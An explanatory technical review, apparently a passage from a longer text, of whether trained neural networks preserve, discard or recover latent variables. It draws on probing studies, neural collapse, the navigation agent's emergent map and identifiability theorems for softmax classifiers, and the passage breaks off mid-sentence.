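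In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) tested how well a linear decoder could reconstruct a convolutional layer's input from its output, which avoids estimating mutual information. The decoder reconstructed the small patches of input that the layer's filters act on, and their score is the share of the patches' variance that it recovered. They compared trained weights with random ones on the same patches, in nine networks trained on ImageNet and four trained on the CIFAR datasets.

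Trained weights preserved less than random weights in 10 of the 13 networks, but the differences were small. Averaged over layers, they ranged from 10.3 percentage points less in AlexNet to 3.9 points more in a ResNet18. In three of those ten networks the difference was below 1 point, which Spiridonov and colleagues consider within the method's uncertainty. The number of directions of variation a layer had to fit into its available channels mattered much more. Training also had opposing effects. Giving random weights the trained weights' singular vectors, which are their input and output directions, usually increased the share recovered, while matching how often the trained units were active reduced it in all 13 networks.

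These scores cover everything in a patch, useful or not, and compare each layer only with its own input. They are evidence that training has no strong general tendency to discard information, but a network could still discard particular variables.

### Probing for shape, texture and colour

Hermann and Lampinen compared how well a linear probe could read particular variables from a network before and after training. Their Trifeature pictures show objects that vary in shape, texture and colour, each at a random position and rotation. They trained AlexNet and the deeper ResNet-50 on seven values of each feature and tested them on combinations that included held-out values. They then trained the probes on separate pictures in which the three features varied independently, so a probe couldn't use colour to guess the shape.

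Untrained networks already contained information about colour, shape and texture. Colour was perfectly decodable from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and from ResNet-50. Shape was less decodable and texture least, though both were well above chance (14.3%). The researchers then trained networks to name one feature while the other two varied independently of it. The named feature became easier to decode, unless it was already perfectly decodable. The irrelevant features became harder to decode than before training but stayed above chance. Training therefore removed some of the irrelevant information, although the loss did not directly require this.

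In the main test of redundancy, two features always went together and each predicted the label perfectly. One of the two always ended up much more decodable:

- When colour and shape both predicted the label, ResNet-50 favoured colour, as AlexNet did in the results described earlier, and shape again became less decodable than before training in the last hidden layer.
- When shape and texture both predicted it, networks favoured shape. Texture became less decodable than before training in AlexNet's last convolutional layer.

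The networks' order of preference among the features matched how easily each could be decoded before training. This fills a gap in the redundancy argument, which allows a network to drop either feature but doesn't predict which. The result also goes further than the claim that redundant variables need not be learned, because training made shape harder to decode even though it was decodable at the start and perfectly predicted the label. Layers where this happened could be a worse starting point for a task about shape than layers with random weights.

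Networks preserved the losing feature no better when the correlation was imperfect. One feature always determined the label, while the second matched the label in between 10% and 90% of pictures, where 10% meant no correlation. Networks suppressed the second feature by about the same amount until the correlation was high, and it became slightly more decodable than before training only at 90%.

### Dropping a variable that would have helped

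Hermann and Lampinen's last experiment also tested features that were not redundant. They trained a small fully connected network on strings of 32 bits. Half of each string contained an easy feature, which a linear rule could extract, and the other half contained a hard one, the exclusive-or of two bits. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied the reliability of the easy one between 50% and 100%.

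The network relied on the hard feature when the easy one was unreliable, but it switched before the two were equally reliable. It already preferred the easy feature when that feature predicted the label 80% of the time. The hard feature was not redundant at that point. The easy one alone left 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the label, and because the two made their errors independently, adding the hard one would have halved this to 0.36. The lowest possible loss therefore required both. The training set had only 256 examples, which may have made the hard feature, an exclusive-or, particularly difficult to find.

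The probes could read the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it. A nonlinear probe trained on 2,048 examples did little better. The probes could often read the easy feature even when it had no connection to the label, and they could read individual input bits with about 80% accuracy. The unused information that a trained network keeps may therefore be mostly what a random network already passes on. A network has to learn to compute a variable that takes several steps, and training doesn't favour learning it unless it helps with the task.

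Overall, the representations of networks trained to name different features of the Trifeature pictures resembled those of untrained networks more than they resembled each other, which fits this explanation. However, all these datasets are artificial, and in the picture experiments the researchers used only linear probes, and only on the upper layers. The suppressed features may have survived in a form that these probes can't detect.

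### Natural images contain many sufficient cues

Ramesh and colleagues found that redundancy is common in natural images too. They split images into bands of detail, from coarse patterns such as large patches of light and dark (low frequencies) to fine texture (high frequencies), and trained a separate network on each band. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, every network exceeded 60% accuracy. One trained on a band of fine detail exceeded 65%, although people can't recognise the objects in that band's images. Networks could also estimate depth, track motion and label the regions of a street scene well using many different bands.

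The bands are not perfectly redundant. Networks did better with more of them, but each addition helped less. On CIFAR-10, Ramesh and colleagues estimated that different bands share much of their information about the label, and that some information is available only when bands are combined. Few bands had much information that the others lacked, apart from those covering the directions in which images vary most. The estimate assumes that images and labels follow a joint bell-curve distribution, which they admit could be a poor approximation.

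A network trained on complete images relied mainly on the coarse patterns. When the researchers removed these from the ImageNet test images, its accuracy fell to chance (0.1%), even though other networks had learned to classify images from the fine detail alone. The test may exaggerate how completely the network ignored fine detail, because the network had never seen images without coarse patterns. Its reliance on coarse patterns matches the preference for the more available of two redundant features. In CIFAR-10 images, 5 of 3,072 directions account for 90% of the variance, and the largest variances in the datasets are more than a million times the smallest. In a linear model, gradient descent would take a million times longer to learn along the weakest direction than along the strongest.

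The trained networks kept some of the redundancy. When Ramesh and colleagues divided the activations of intermediate layers into bands in the same way, many of the bands still predicted the class. So training had not reduced each layer to a single compact code for the label. But this is evidence only of redundant coding, because the bands could all reflect the same coarse patterns in the image.

Ramesh and colleagues see an advantage in this redundancy. If many tasks can be solved using the same dominant patterns, a learner doesn't need a new set of features each time its task changes. That holds only for new tasks whose answers can be predicted from the patterns it kept.

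## Variables the training task never asked for

Under the redundancy argument, a classifier could discard an object's position, but researchers often find position encoded in classifiers anyway. In 2016, neuroscientists showed a network trained only to categorise photographs pictures of 64 new objects at varying positions, sizes and angles, each on an unrelated background. They then fitted linear readouts to the network's activations. Position, size and pose (the way an object is turned) varied independently of category, but all three were most readable from the top hidden layer. The researchers saw the same trend in macaques, where the last stage of the ventral stream, the brain pathway associated with recognising objects, encoded these properties more explicitly than earlier stages.

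The object's position became easier to read in deeper layers, whereas it should have become harder if the network had only kept information already in the pixels. Adding up the brightness in each part of the picture doesn't locate an object against a cluttered background, so earlier layers must have helped to locate it.

### Training on distance alone

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*, also trained networks to estimate the spatial properties themselves. They used a 3D graphics engine to render 1.3 million pictures, each showing one of 548 object models from 117 categories in a random position and pose against a random background. They trained networks with the same architecture, ResNet-50, on the same pictures but with different targets.

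Xie and colleagues then compared the networks with macaque brains using Brain-Score, a public platform that fits a linear readout from a network's activations to the recorded responses of neurons and tests the readout on other pictures. The neural score below is an average over four areas of the ventral stream. The behavioural score measures how closely the network's categorisations match those of primates.

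| Training target | Outputs | Neural score | Behavioural score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | – | 0.238 | 0.020 |
| Distance from the camera | 1 | 0.399 | 0.107 |
| Horizontal and vertical position | 2 | 0.405 | 0.072 |
| Rotation | 6 | 0.403 | 0.171 |
| Category | 117 | 0.412 | 0.440 |
| All targets, including the specific object | 674 | 0.411 | 0.413 |

A network trained to output one number, the distance, scored 97% as high on neural alignment as a network trained on everything. Random weights already score 58% as high, so distance training gave 93% of the improvement over random weights that training on everything gave. More data would probably not have separated the networks, because in a further test with up to 100 million pictures, the scores levelled off somewhere between 1 and 10 million.

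To compare the networks directly, Xie and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two layers arrange the same pictures in the same way. If the rows of X and Y hold the two layers' activations for each picture, with the averages subtracted, then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A value of 1 means that the layers match up to a rotation and a change of overall scale. For this analysis the researchers used the smaller ResNet-18 and 2,000 new pictures. In the early and middle layers, networks with different targets were often no less alike than networks with the same target and different random starting weights. They diverged in the last few layers, and the networks trained on rotation diverged most.

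### Similar scores, different contents

High similarity under CKA doesn't show that two networks represent the same variables. Suppose one network's hidden layer holds (10c, s) and another's holds (10c, p), where colour c, shape s and position p are independent and each is +1 or −1. The layers have only colour in common, but their CKA is 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999, because colour accounts for nearly all the variation in both.

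The neural score has a similar weakness. The readout can give weight to any activations that help predict the neurons and ignore the rest, so networks that represent different things can score equally well. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well, After Training and Fitting* reports similar scores across a range of architectures after the researchers reweighted the networks' features and layers to fit the brain data. Such scores can also hide differences between networks and the brain. *Limits to visual representational correspondence between convolutional neural networks and the human brain* reports that object representations become more tolerant of changes in viewing conditions in higher human visual areas, but less tolerant in higher layers of 14 convolutional networks.

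In the table, the networks trained on distance and on category have nearly equal neural scores, but their behavioural scores differ by a factor of four. The behavioural test involves categorising, so it favours the network trained on category, but it still shows that the two networks don't make the same information equally available near the output.

Xie and colleagues make a reasonable argument that the networks don't each predict a different part of the brain's activity. If they did, training on two targets together should raise the score noticeably, but a network trained on both distance and position scored 0.407, barely more than one trained on position alone. They still think current measures probably miss subtle differences, especially in late layers.

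### Varying what the task ignores

Decoding a particular variable gives more direct evidence of what a network represents. Xie and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks to estimate distance, position or rotation, without giving them category labels. They trained some networks on pictures from all 117 categories and others on the same number of pictures from a single category. They then froze the networks and fitted linear probes to decode category at several layers, using 2,000 new pictures that varied in every respect. They repeated this with six random starts per condition and five splits of the probe data.

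Category was easier to decode from the intermediate layers of the networks that had trained on all 117 categories, so variation in category led them to represent it better. The variation might instead have taught them to ignore category, making it harder to decode.

A second version of the experiment varied position instead. In one training set the camera pointed straight at each object, keeping it in the centre, and in the other the object's position varied. Variation again made position more decodable in the intermediate layers, whether the target was distance, rotation or category. But in the networks trained on category, variation made position less decodable in the last two layers. The first of these layers removes some information about position by averaging each feature over the whole picture, but the networks trained on either set had this layer, so it can't explain the difference.

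These results count against the simplest version of the redundancy argument, in which training removes any variable the labels don't include. They are weaker evidence that networks actively learn such variables. A network trained on only one category may do badly on the probe's pictures only because the other 116 categories are unfamiliar. Xie and colleagues also say that the size of the effect and its mechanism need more study.

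### Why the variables stay

Some of this information comes from the input, since even random weights preserve a good deal of it. But training must also contribute, because networks trained on spatial targets usually allowed much better decoding of category than untrained networks did. Hermann and Lampinen found that training partly suppressed irrelevant features, but they probed only upper layers. The two findings are compatible if training builds up non-target variables in the middle of a network and reduces them near the end.

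Another explanation is that different tasks share their early steps. To name an object or judge its distance, a network first has to separate the object from the background, and detecting edges and outlines helps with both tasks. This fits the high similarity of the early layers, though the CKA example shows why we can't use that similarity to determine which variables the layers contain.

A variable can also be necessary for an intermediate step even though the label never mentions it. Xie and colleagues scaled all their objects so that their longest sides were equal, which makes apparent size a useful clue to distance. But apparent size also depends on pose. For a thin rod of length L at distance z, turned at an angle θ to the line of sight, the apparent length is roughly proportional to

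L sin θ / z

A rod seen side-on (θ = 90°) from 4 metres looks as long as one at 30° from 2 metres. A network that judges distance from apparent length therefore has to correct for pose, which adds information about distance that apparent length alone doesn't provide. Rotation similarly depends on category, because each object's angles are measured from a standard view of that object. Xie and colleagues find it harder to explain why estimating position should require category.

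A network can correct for a variable without erasing it. *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks* calls a representation factorised if different variables change its activity along perpendicular directions. If a hidden layer holds shape and position as (s, p), an output with weights (1, 0) depends only on shape, but a probe with weights (0, 1) can still read position perfectly. The same paper found that factorisation of category and position increases along the macaque ventral stream together with invariance, the tendency of responses to one variable to stay the same when another changes.

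### Neural collapse

Near the output, long training can push a classifier towards removing everything except the label. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three kinds of image network on seven datasets, and continued after the networks had classified almost every training picture correctly. The loss kept falling, and the activations that feed the final classifier went through the neural collapse mentioned earlier, which has four parts:

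- Training pictures of the same class come to have the same activations, equal to the class average.
- The class averages, measured from the overall average, become equally long and spread as far apart as possible. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(C − 1), so eight shapes would be about 98° apart.
- The final classifier's weights for each class line up with that class's average.
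- The network's answer becomes whichever class has the nearest average.

Complete collapse would therefore erase position from this layer, at least for the training pictures.

Real networks approach this state gradually. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that the state's features begin to appear before the training error reaches zero. How closely a network approaches it may depend on the conditions listed in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026): the number of parameters, the loss and how the network is optimised.

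The standard measurement also leaves room for position to survive. Papyan and colleagues tracked the first part of neural collapse with the quantity

Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C

where Σ_W describes how activations vary within classes, Σ_B describes how the class averages vary, † is a kind of matrix inverse, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. This counts only variation along directions in which the class averages differ. In the layer that holds (s, p), with shape as the label and position independent of it, the averages differ only along the first direction. The quantity is therefore zero even though position is still there at full size. The formal definition is stricter, since it requires all variation within classes to vanish. But a low value of this measure shows only that the classes have become well separated, which a factorised representation can also achieve.

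Collapse on training pictures may not extend to new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 did not collapse on test pictures. In several settings, more collapse on the training set went with worse performance on new pictures or on other tasks. Papyan and colleagues had found that the extra training raised test accuracy by a median of 0.35 percentage points, but two of their three networks got worse on ImageNet.

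Their measurements cover only the last hidden layer. In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, the classifiers that became less sensitive to position in their last two layers represented it better in their middle layers. A probe on the last layer can therefore miss a variable that the network has extracted in an earlier one.

### A map in a blind agent's memory

*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) studied a variable that no single input contains, the layout of a house. A simulated robot was trained to reach a given point in a house it had never visited, such as 5 metres north and 2 metres west of the start. At each step it could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10° or stop. It had no camera or touch sensor and received only the goal and its own position and direction. The reward depended on getting closer to the goal and stopping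 there, and had no separate term for walls.

The agent reached the goal in 95.1% of trials in new houses. Its path efficiency was 62.9%, where 100% means reaching the goal by the shortest route every time. A hand-written rule that heads for the goal and follows any wall it meets scored 46% on the same measure, even when given the direction to turn at each wall.

This task requires remembering the walls. The agent's current reading can be the same in two houses even if the way ahead is clear in one and blocked in the other, and the agent can tell them apart only by what happened when it tried to move. Obstacles it has already met therefore add information about the best action, so the redundancy argument itself implies that a good agent should remember them. When the researchers limited the agent's memory to the current step, its success rate fell to nearly zero. Its performance improved as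 the memory got longer, up to about 1,000 steps. A linear probe on the memory could also detect whether the last action had caused a collision, with 98% accuracy.

To test whether the memory contained a usable map, Wijmans and colleagues copied it into a second agent at the start of the same journey. The second agent had been trained to use such memories but had never seen the house. Its path efficiency was 85.0%, which was 13 percentage points higher than when it received an empty memory or one produced by an untrained network. Comparing the 85.0% with the first agent's 62.9% exaggerates the benefit, partly because the test left out journeys that the first agent had failed to complete. The memory helped equally on the return journey, and the second agent took shortcuts through places the first had not visited, so the memory was more than a list of moves to repeat.

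The researchers also trained a network to draw a floor plan from the agent's memory. Its plans overlapped with the true ones by an average of 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for plans drawn from an untrained agent's memory. The overlap is the area open in both plans divided by the area open in either. Some of the detail came from what the drawing network had learned about houses in general, such as that walls are often parallel.

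The map was selective. The agent remembered where it had been less well for detours into dead ends than for the rest of its route. This also fits the redundancy argument, since such detours are of little use for reaching the goal.

Changing the training conditions removed the need for a map. Agents trained in one house with fixed coordinates memorised its shortest paths and never succeeded in a new house. The evidence for a map is mixed in agents with a depth camera, which have less reason to remember walls they can see. Floor plans from an untrained agent's memory were slightly better than those from a trained agent's by the overlap measure (42.9% against 40.1%), but worse by a measure that gives open and blocked areas equal weight (53.1% against 61.8%). Wijmans and colleagues suspect that maps emerge only when the task has no easier solution.

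## When one classification task provably recovers the variables

Probing experiments can show that a network has learned variables that are absent from its labels, but they can't show which conditions guarantee that training will produce them. Identifiability theorems address this question. A representation is identifiable if perfect knowledge of the data distribution would determine it uniquely, apart from harmless differences such as a change of units. These theorems usually assume unlimited data and a perfectly trained model, so they don't cover memorisation.

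### What unlabelled data leave open

Suppose two independent variables, z₁ and z₂, each follow a standard bell curve and generate a set of unlabelled pictures. The variables u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent and follow the same bell curve, and a generator that first converts u back into z produces the same pictures. We therefore cannot tell from the pictures, however many we have, which pair generated them, even though changing z₁ alone changes both u₁ and u₂.

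Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that for any set of two or more independent continuous variables, there are infinitely many alternative sets that fit the data equally well and in which every new variable depends on every old one. A representation that is disentangled for one set is therefore entangled for another.

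In the example, a linear probe could still recover z₁ from u₁ and u₂. Unlabelled data don't guarantee even this linear recovery. Rotating each point (z₁, z₂) about the origin by an angle equal to its distance from the origin gives new variables with the same distribution as the originals, because the bell curve looks the same in every direction. But no linear probe can recover z₁ exactly from these new variables.

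*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that, despite the theorem, some models may naturally settle on the true variables in practice. This requires the learner's inductive bias to match the data. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. Random seeds and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels.

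### Why equal probabilities imply similar features

Labels add information that can rule out many of these alternatives. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2021), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied models that end in a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities. This includes most classifiers and language models. The network computes M features f(x) from the input and has a weight vector g(y) for each class y. The probability of a class is

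p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where the sum is over all classes y′. Dividing the probability of class a by that of class b cancels the sum, and taking the logarithm gives

log [p(a|x) / p(b|x)] = (g(a) − g(b))·f(x)

Suppose a second network, with features f′ and weight vectors g′, assigns the same probabilities. The left-hand side is then the same for both networks, so

(g(a) − g(b))·f(x) = (g′(a) − g′(b))·f′(x)

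This holds for every pair of classes. Choose M pairs, and stack the first network's differences as the rows of a matrix L and the second network's as the rows of L′. Then

L f(x) = L′ f′(x)

and if both matrices are invertible, f(x) = L⁻¹L′ f′(x). One fixed matrix converts the second network's features into the first's for every input, which is what linear identifiability means.

For L to be invertible, the M differences must be independent. K classes give at most K − 1 independent differences, because every difference is a combination of g(2) − g(1), g(3) − g(1), …, g(K) − g(1). The argument therefore needs at least M + 1 classes. A yes/no label gives only one difference, so it determines the features only along the direction that gives the log-odds of "yes". The other directions are not determined unless the network is also trained to predict other labels.

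Language models easily meet this condition, but image classifiers often don't. GPT-2 has about 50,000 possible output tokens and at most a few thousand features. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has 2,048 features and only 1,000 classes, so even if two such networks gave identical probabilities, at least 1,049 directions in their features could still be unconstrained.

To test the theorem on real networks, Roeder and colleagues measured the mean canonical correlation between pairs of representations, which is 1 if a linear transformation turns one into the other and 0 if they are uncorrelated. When two networks were trained to sort points in a plane into 18 classes by angle, the correlation rose to nearly 1 during training. Other networks learned to match the top and bottom patches of CIFAR-10 images, and their features became more alike with more data, longer training and more hidden units.

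The researchers also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The last layer's features had a mean correlation close to 1 between models, higher than in three earlier layers. This fits the theorem, which covers only the features that feed the softmax. Braun and colleagues showed with their networks how much earlier layers can differ between models with the same outputs.

### Agreement between networks and recovery of the variables

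Two networks can agree with each other without having found the true variables. In the coloured-shapes world, suppose one network reads only colour and another reads only shape. On every training picture, both give the correct label a probability of 99% and split the rest equally among the other seven labels. Their features can then be identical on the training pictures, as the theorem allows, yet they respond differently to a green triangle, which is not in the training data. The derivation applies only to inputs from the training distribution.

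Recovery is a stronger property, and proving it requires assumptions about how the latent variables produced the data. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, supply such assumptions for ordinary classification. In their process, nature makes each example in three steps:

1. It picks a class c, with all classes equally likely.
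2. It draws a latent vector z of length 1 in d dimensions, with a probability density proportional to exp(κ v_c·z). The points cluster around the class's centre v_c on a sphere, and a larger κ makes the cluster tighter. This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a bell curve wrapped around a sphere.
3. It turns z into the observation x with a fixed continuous function that never gives two latent vectors the same observation.

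The classes must also be diverse, meaning that the differences between their centres span all d dimensions. As before, this takes at least d + 1 classes. Reizinger and colleagues prove that if a network with d features reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy loss on this data, its features are a linear function of z.

The proof can reuse the derivation for two networks. By Bayes' theorem, the true probability of each class is

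p(c|z) = exp(κ v_c·z) / Σ exp(κ v_c′·z)

This is a softmax with features z and weight vectors κv_c. The loss is lowest only when the network's probabilities match the true ones, so the true process can take the place of the second network:

W f(x) = κ V z

The rows of W are differences between the network's weight vectors, and the rows of V are the matching differences between the centres. Diversity lets us choose d classes whose differences make V invertible, so z = V⁻¹W f(x)/κ.

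For example, if three class centres lie on a circle at 0°, 120° and 240°, with κ = 2, then points at 30° and −30° both belong to the first class with probability 83%. But the point at 30° has a 15% chance of belonging to the second class and a 3% chance of belonging to the third, while these figures are reversed for the point at −30°. A network that reproduces the probabilities has to tell the two points apart. With only two classes, centred at 0° and 180°, the points would have identical probabilities and the network could treat them as the same point.

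The theorem is therefore compatible with the redundancy argument. Its assumptions ensure that every latent direction affects the probability of some label, so no direction is redundant. In the coloured-shapes world, position has no effect on the label, so in a model of this kind the class centres would not differ along the position directions. V could not be invertible, and there would be no guarantee that the network learned position. *Complete or Sparse* (2026), which also studies classification with softmax labels, calls the number of independent directions in the true class weights the "effective dimensionality". If this number is smaller than the number of latent variables, the labels provide no information about the remaining directions beyond what the other directions already give.

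Reizinger and colleagues also prove a version for DIET, a method that gives every training example its own label and trains the network to recognise altered copies of it. They conclude that an almost arbitrary classification task can be enough to recover the variables. The "almost" matters because labels assigned completely at random would give every class the same distribution of z, and all the differences in V would be zero.

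### Breaking the premises one at a time

To test the theorem, Reizinger and colleagues generated latent vectors, passed them through an invertible neural network, and trained a classifier on its outputs. They then fitted a linear map from the classifier's features to the true latent vectors and measured R² on new data. The baseline had five dimensions, 100 classes and κ = 10.

| Change from the baseline | R² |
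|---|---|
| None | 99.8% |
| 10 classes | 97.5% |
| 1,000 or 10,000 classes | 99.8% |
| 10 dimensions | 97.2% |
| 20 dimensions | 82.1% |
| Looser clusters (κ = 5) | 99.7% |
| Tighter clusters (κ = 50) | 65.5% |
| Normal distribution around each centre | 99.6% |
| Laplace distribution around each centre | 85.4% |

Only the last two rows depart from the assumed process, but the lowest score comes from tight clusters, which the theorem allows. The theorem also assumes that training reaches the global optimum, and with tight clusters it doesn't. In the earlier example of three classes on a circle, now with κ = 50, the probability of the second class is about 10⁻³⁰ for a point at 8° and 10⁻³⁵ for a point at −8°. The difference still identifies the point in principle, but it has almost no effect on the loss. Reizinger and colleagues explain that once a network has nearly solved the task using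 coarse features, the remaining gradient is so weak that random variation between batches swamps it. In their DIET experiments, larger batches improved recovery. They explain the drop at 20 dimensions similarly.

In further DIET experiments with only 10 classes, R² was extremely low when there were 10 or 20 latent dimensions. This was expected, because d latent dimensions require at least d + 1 classes.

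The theorem assumes that the network has exactly as many features as there are latent dimensions, but nobody knows the right number for photographs. Having extra features is not a serious problem for decoding. The equation z = V⁻¹W f(x)/κ still holds, so a linear probe can read z, though the features may also contain other information. With fewer features than latent dimensions, the network can't match the true probabilities. Recovery therefore requires more classes than latent dimensions, but not necessarily more classes than features. ImageNet's 1,000 classes could be enough for up to 999 latent dimensions, even in a ResNet-50, whose features may differ from those of another ResNet-50.

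The shape of the variation within each class matters too. With normal noise, the log-probability of one class relative to another changes steadily as z moves, as it does in the assumed process. With Laplace noise, the density is proportional to exp(−|zᵢ − vᵢ|) in each coordinate. Once zᵢ lies beyond both class centres, moving it further changes both densities by the same factor, so the label probabilities stop changing and the network doesn't need to track zᵢ there to predict the label. This probably explains much of the lower score for Laplace noise. Reizinger and colleagues found that recovery improved when they cut off the distribution's tails, which is consistent with this explanation.

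Real data may violate several other assumptions. Classes are rarely equally common, and an object's pose has a different geometry from a point on a sphere. The theory for DIET also treats two altered copies of a picture as no more alike than two different examples of the same class, but a cropped photograph of a dog resembles the original far more than it resembles a photograph of another dog.

Recovery can survive some violations of the theorem's assumptions. R² barely fell when the researchers replaced up to 80% of the labels with random ones, which the theorem doesn't explain. They suggest that evenly spread noise shouldn't change the optimal scores, but this can't be exactly right. With 100 classes and 80% noise, no class can have a probability above about 21%, so the optimal probabilities are much flatter and their logarithms are no longer linear in z.

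### Toy images and photographs

Reizinger and colleagues then used DisLib, a collection of image datasets with known latent variables. On each dataset, they trained a ResNet18 to predict the category and used linear readouts to predict other variables. The table gives the correlation between predicted and true values for some of these variables.

| Dataset and variable | From raw pixels | From the trained network |
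|---|---|---|
| dSprites, horizontal position | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| dSprites, scale | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Shapes 3D, object size | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| Shapes 3D, viewing angle | 0.04 | 0.93 |
| MPI 3D (real photographs), horizontal position | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| MPI 3D (real photographs), vertical position | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| smallNORB, camera elevation | 0.15 | 0.79 |

These are large improvements over the pixels, but the theorem doesn't explain them. dSprites has only three shapes, and its pictures combine every shape with every position, so the label carries no information about position. The results look more like the findings of Xie and colleagues, in which networks represented variables that the labels didn't require. Reizinger and colleagues didn't compare these readouts with ones from untrained networks, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from training.

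For photographs, the researchers did compare trained networks with untrained networks and raw pixels. They used ImageNet-X, which has human annotations of 16 ways in which an ImageNet picture can be unusual, such as being darker than normal or showing an unusual pose. They fitted linear classifiers to the features of a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, both trained on ImageNet, using equal numbers of positive and negative examples so that chance accuracy was 50%. The classifiers detected most factors significantly better than chance. Linear classifiers could also detect some factors, including "darker" and "brighter", from untrained networks or raw pixels.

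Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that these factors are probably not the true latent variables behind the photographs. They also suggest that ordinary training may reduce shortcut learning, because shape was decodable. Decoding alone doesn't show this, since the classifier may not use the information about shape.

### Nearly equal outputs, different features

The theorems require exactly equal probabilities, which trained networks never have. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) asked whether nearly equal probabilities guarantee nearly equivalent features. They measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average difference between two models' log-probabilities, weighted by the first model's probabilities. It is zero only if the two models assign exactly the same probabilities.

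They proved that a small KL divergence between two networks' predictions does not guarantee similar representations. Suppose both networks give "cat" a probability of about 99.99% for a photograph of a cat. The first gives "dog" a probability of 10⁻⁴ and "truck" 10⁻⁸, and the second swaps these two probabilities. The KL divergence for this picture is only about 0.0009. But the derivation for two networks uses logarithms of probability ratios, and the log-odds of "dog" against "truck" are +9.2 in the first network and −9.2 in the second. The first network may place cats near dogs while the second places them near trucks.

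The proof extends this idea to whole datasets. Nielsen and colleagues arrange the clusters of features in a different order in each network, then keep the features fixed and lengthen the class weight vectors to make both networks more confident. In a simulation, lengthening the vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation between the features never rose above 0.001. If each input has only one correct label, both networks can also get arbitrarily close to zero loss. A developer therefore can't infer from a very low loss that a network is close to the solution in Reizinger and colleagues' theorem.

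Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in trained networks. They trained ResNet18 models on CIFAR-10 with only two features, so that they could plot the features. The truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships in one model, but between automobiles and horses in another. The two models had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their features was only 0.55. This shows that equally good models can organise their features differently. It is weaker evidence about models with nearly identical outputs, because the KL divergence between these two was about 1.1, and networks normally have far more than two features.

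Two models provably have similar representations if they are close enough by a stricter measure. Nielsen and colleagues defined a distance based on how much the differences between two models' log-probabilities vary across inputs and labels, so even very unlikely labels count. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the models' M-dimensional representations is at most 2Mε, on a scale where 1 already means no similarity. The bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), or about 0.00065 for a model with 768 features. The two CIFAR-10 models were about 1.55 apart, far above the limit of 0.25 for two features.

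Larger networks may come closer to satisfying such a condition. Nielsen and colleagues trained small networks to classify points in a plane and found that increasing the width from 16 to 256 units brought the networks' outputs closer to each other under the stricter distance and made their features more alike. This agrees with the trend Roeder and colleagues found, but neither result shows that the shared features are the true variables.

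A small KL divergence between two models can also be enough to make their representations similar, if the models never assign very low probabilities. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) proves that if every probability is at least τ, the difference between the two models' representations is at most proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. But the bound contains the factor 2|log τ|/√τ, which is about 440 when τ is 0.001 and about 28,000 when τ is one in a million. The bound is therefore weakest for confident classifiers, which give unlikely labels very small probabilities.

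## Whether predicting the next token requires the hidden state

The redundancy argument implies that a network predicting the next move in a game need not distinguish two positions that allow the same next moves. But those positions may allow different moves later, which the network will also have to predict. Sequence models are therefore under a pressure to track the hidden state of a process, and picture classifiers are not. The strength of this pressure depends on how close the model comes to perfect prediction and on how its architecture stores the past.

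### States as sets of possible futures

A deterministic finite automaton is a machine with a finite set of states. Each token moves it from one state to another by a fixed rule, and each state allows only some tokens. A street map is one example, where the states are intersections, the tokens are directions such as "north", and an intersection allows a direction if a street leaves it that way.

Someone who sees only the tokens can still define the states. Two histories lead to the same state if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. On a regular grid of two-way streets, "north, east" and "east, north" end at the same corner, so the same continuations are legal after each. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, grouping histories in this way gives the smallest automaton that produces the legal sequences, with one state for each group. For any two of its states, there is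 therefore at least one continuation that is legal from one but not the other, though it may be long.

### Exact and nearly exact prediction

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, prove that a model can generate exactly the sequences an automaton allows if and only if, after every legal history, it gives positive probability to all the legal next tokens and no others. This follows directly from the fact that a sequence is legal when each token is legal after the ones before it.

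They say that such a model "recovers" the automaton, but the term describes only its outputs. A table listing the legal next tokens after every history would also meet the condition. The condition must hold for every legal history, and any training set contains only a tiny fraction of them.

A model can predict the next token almost correctly without representing the state. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of Connect-4 in which two players drop disks into seven columns until the whole board is full. The state is the height of each column, and a move is legal unless its column is full. Suppose a model gives every column a probability of 1/7, regardless of the moves so far. If each column can hold 1,000 disks, no column is full in (1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 99.3% of the possible states, so all the model's predictions are legal in those states.

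Testing longer continuations exposes such a model. Vafa and colleagues propose two tests:

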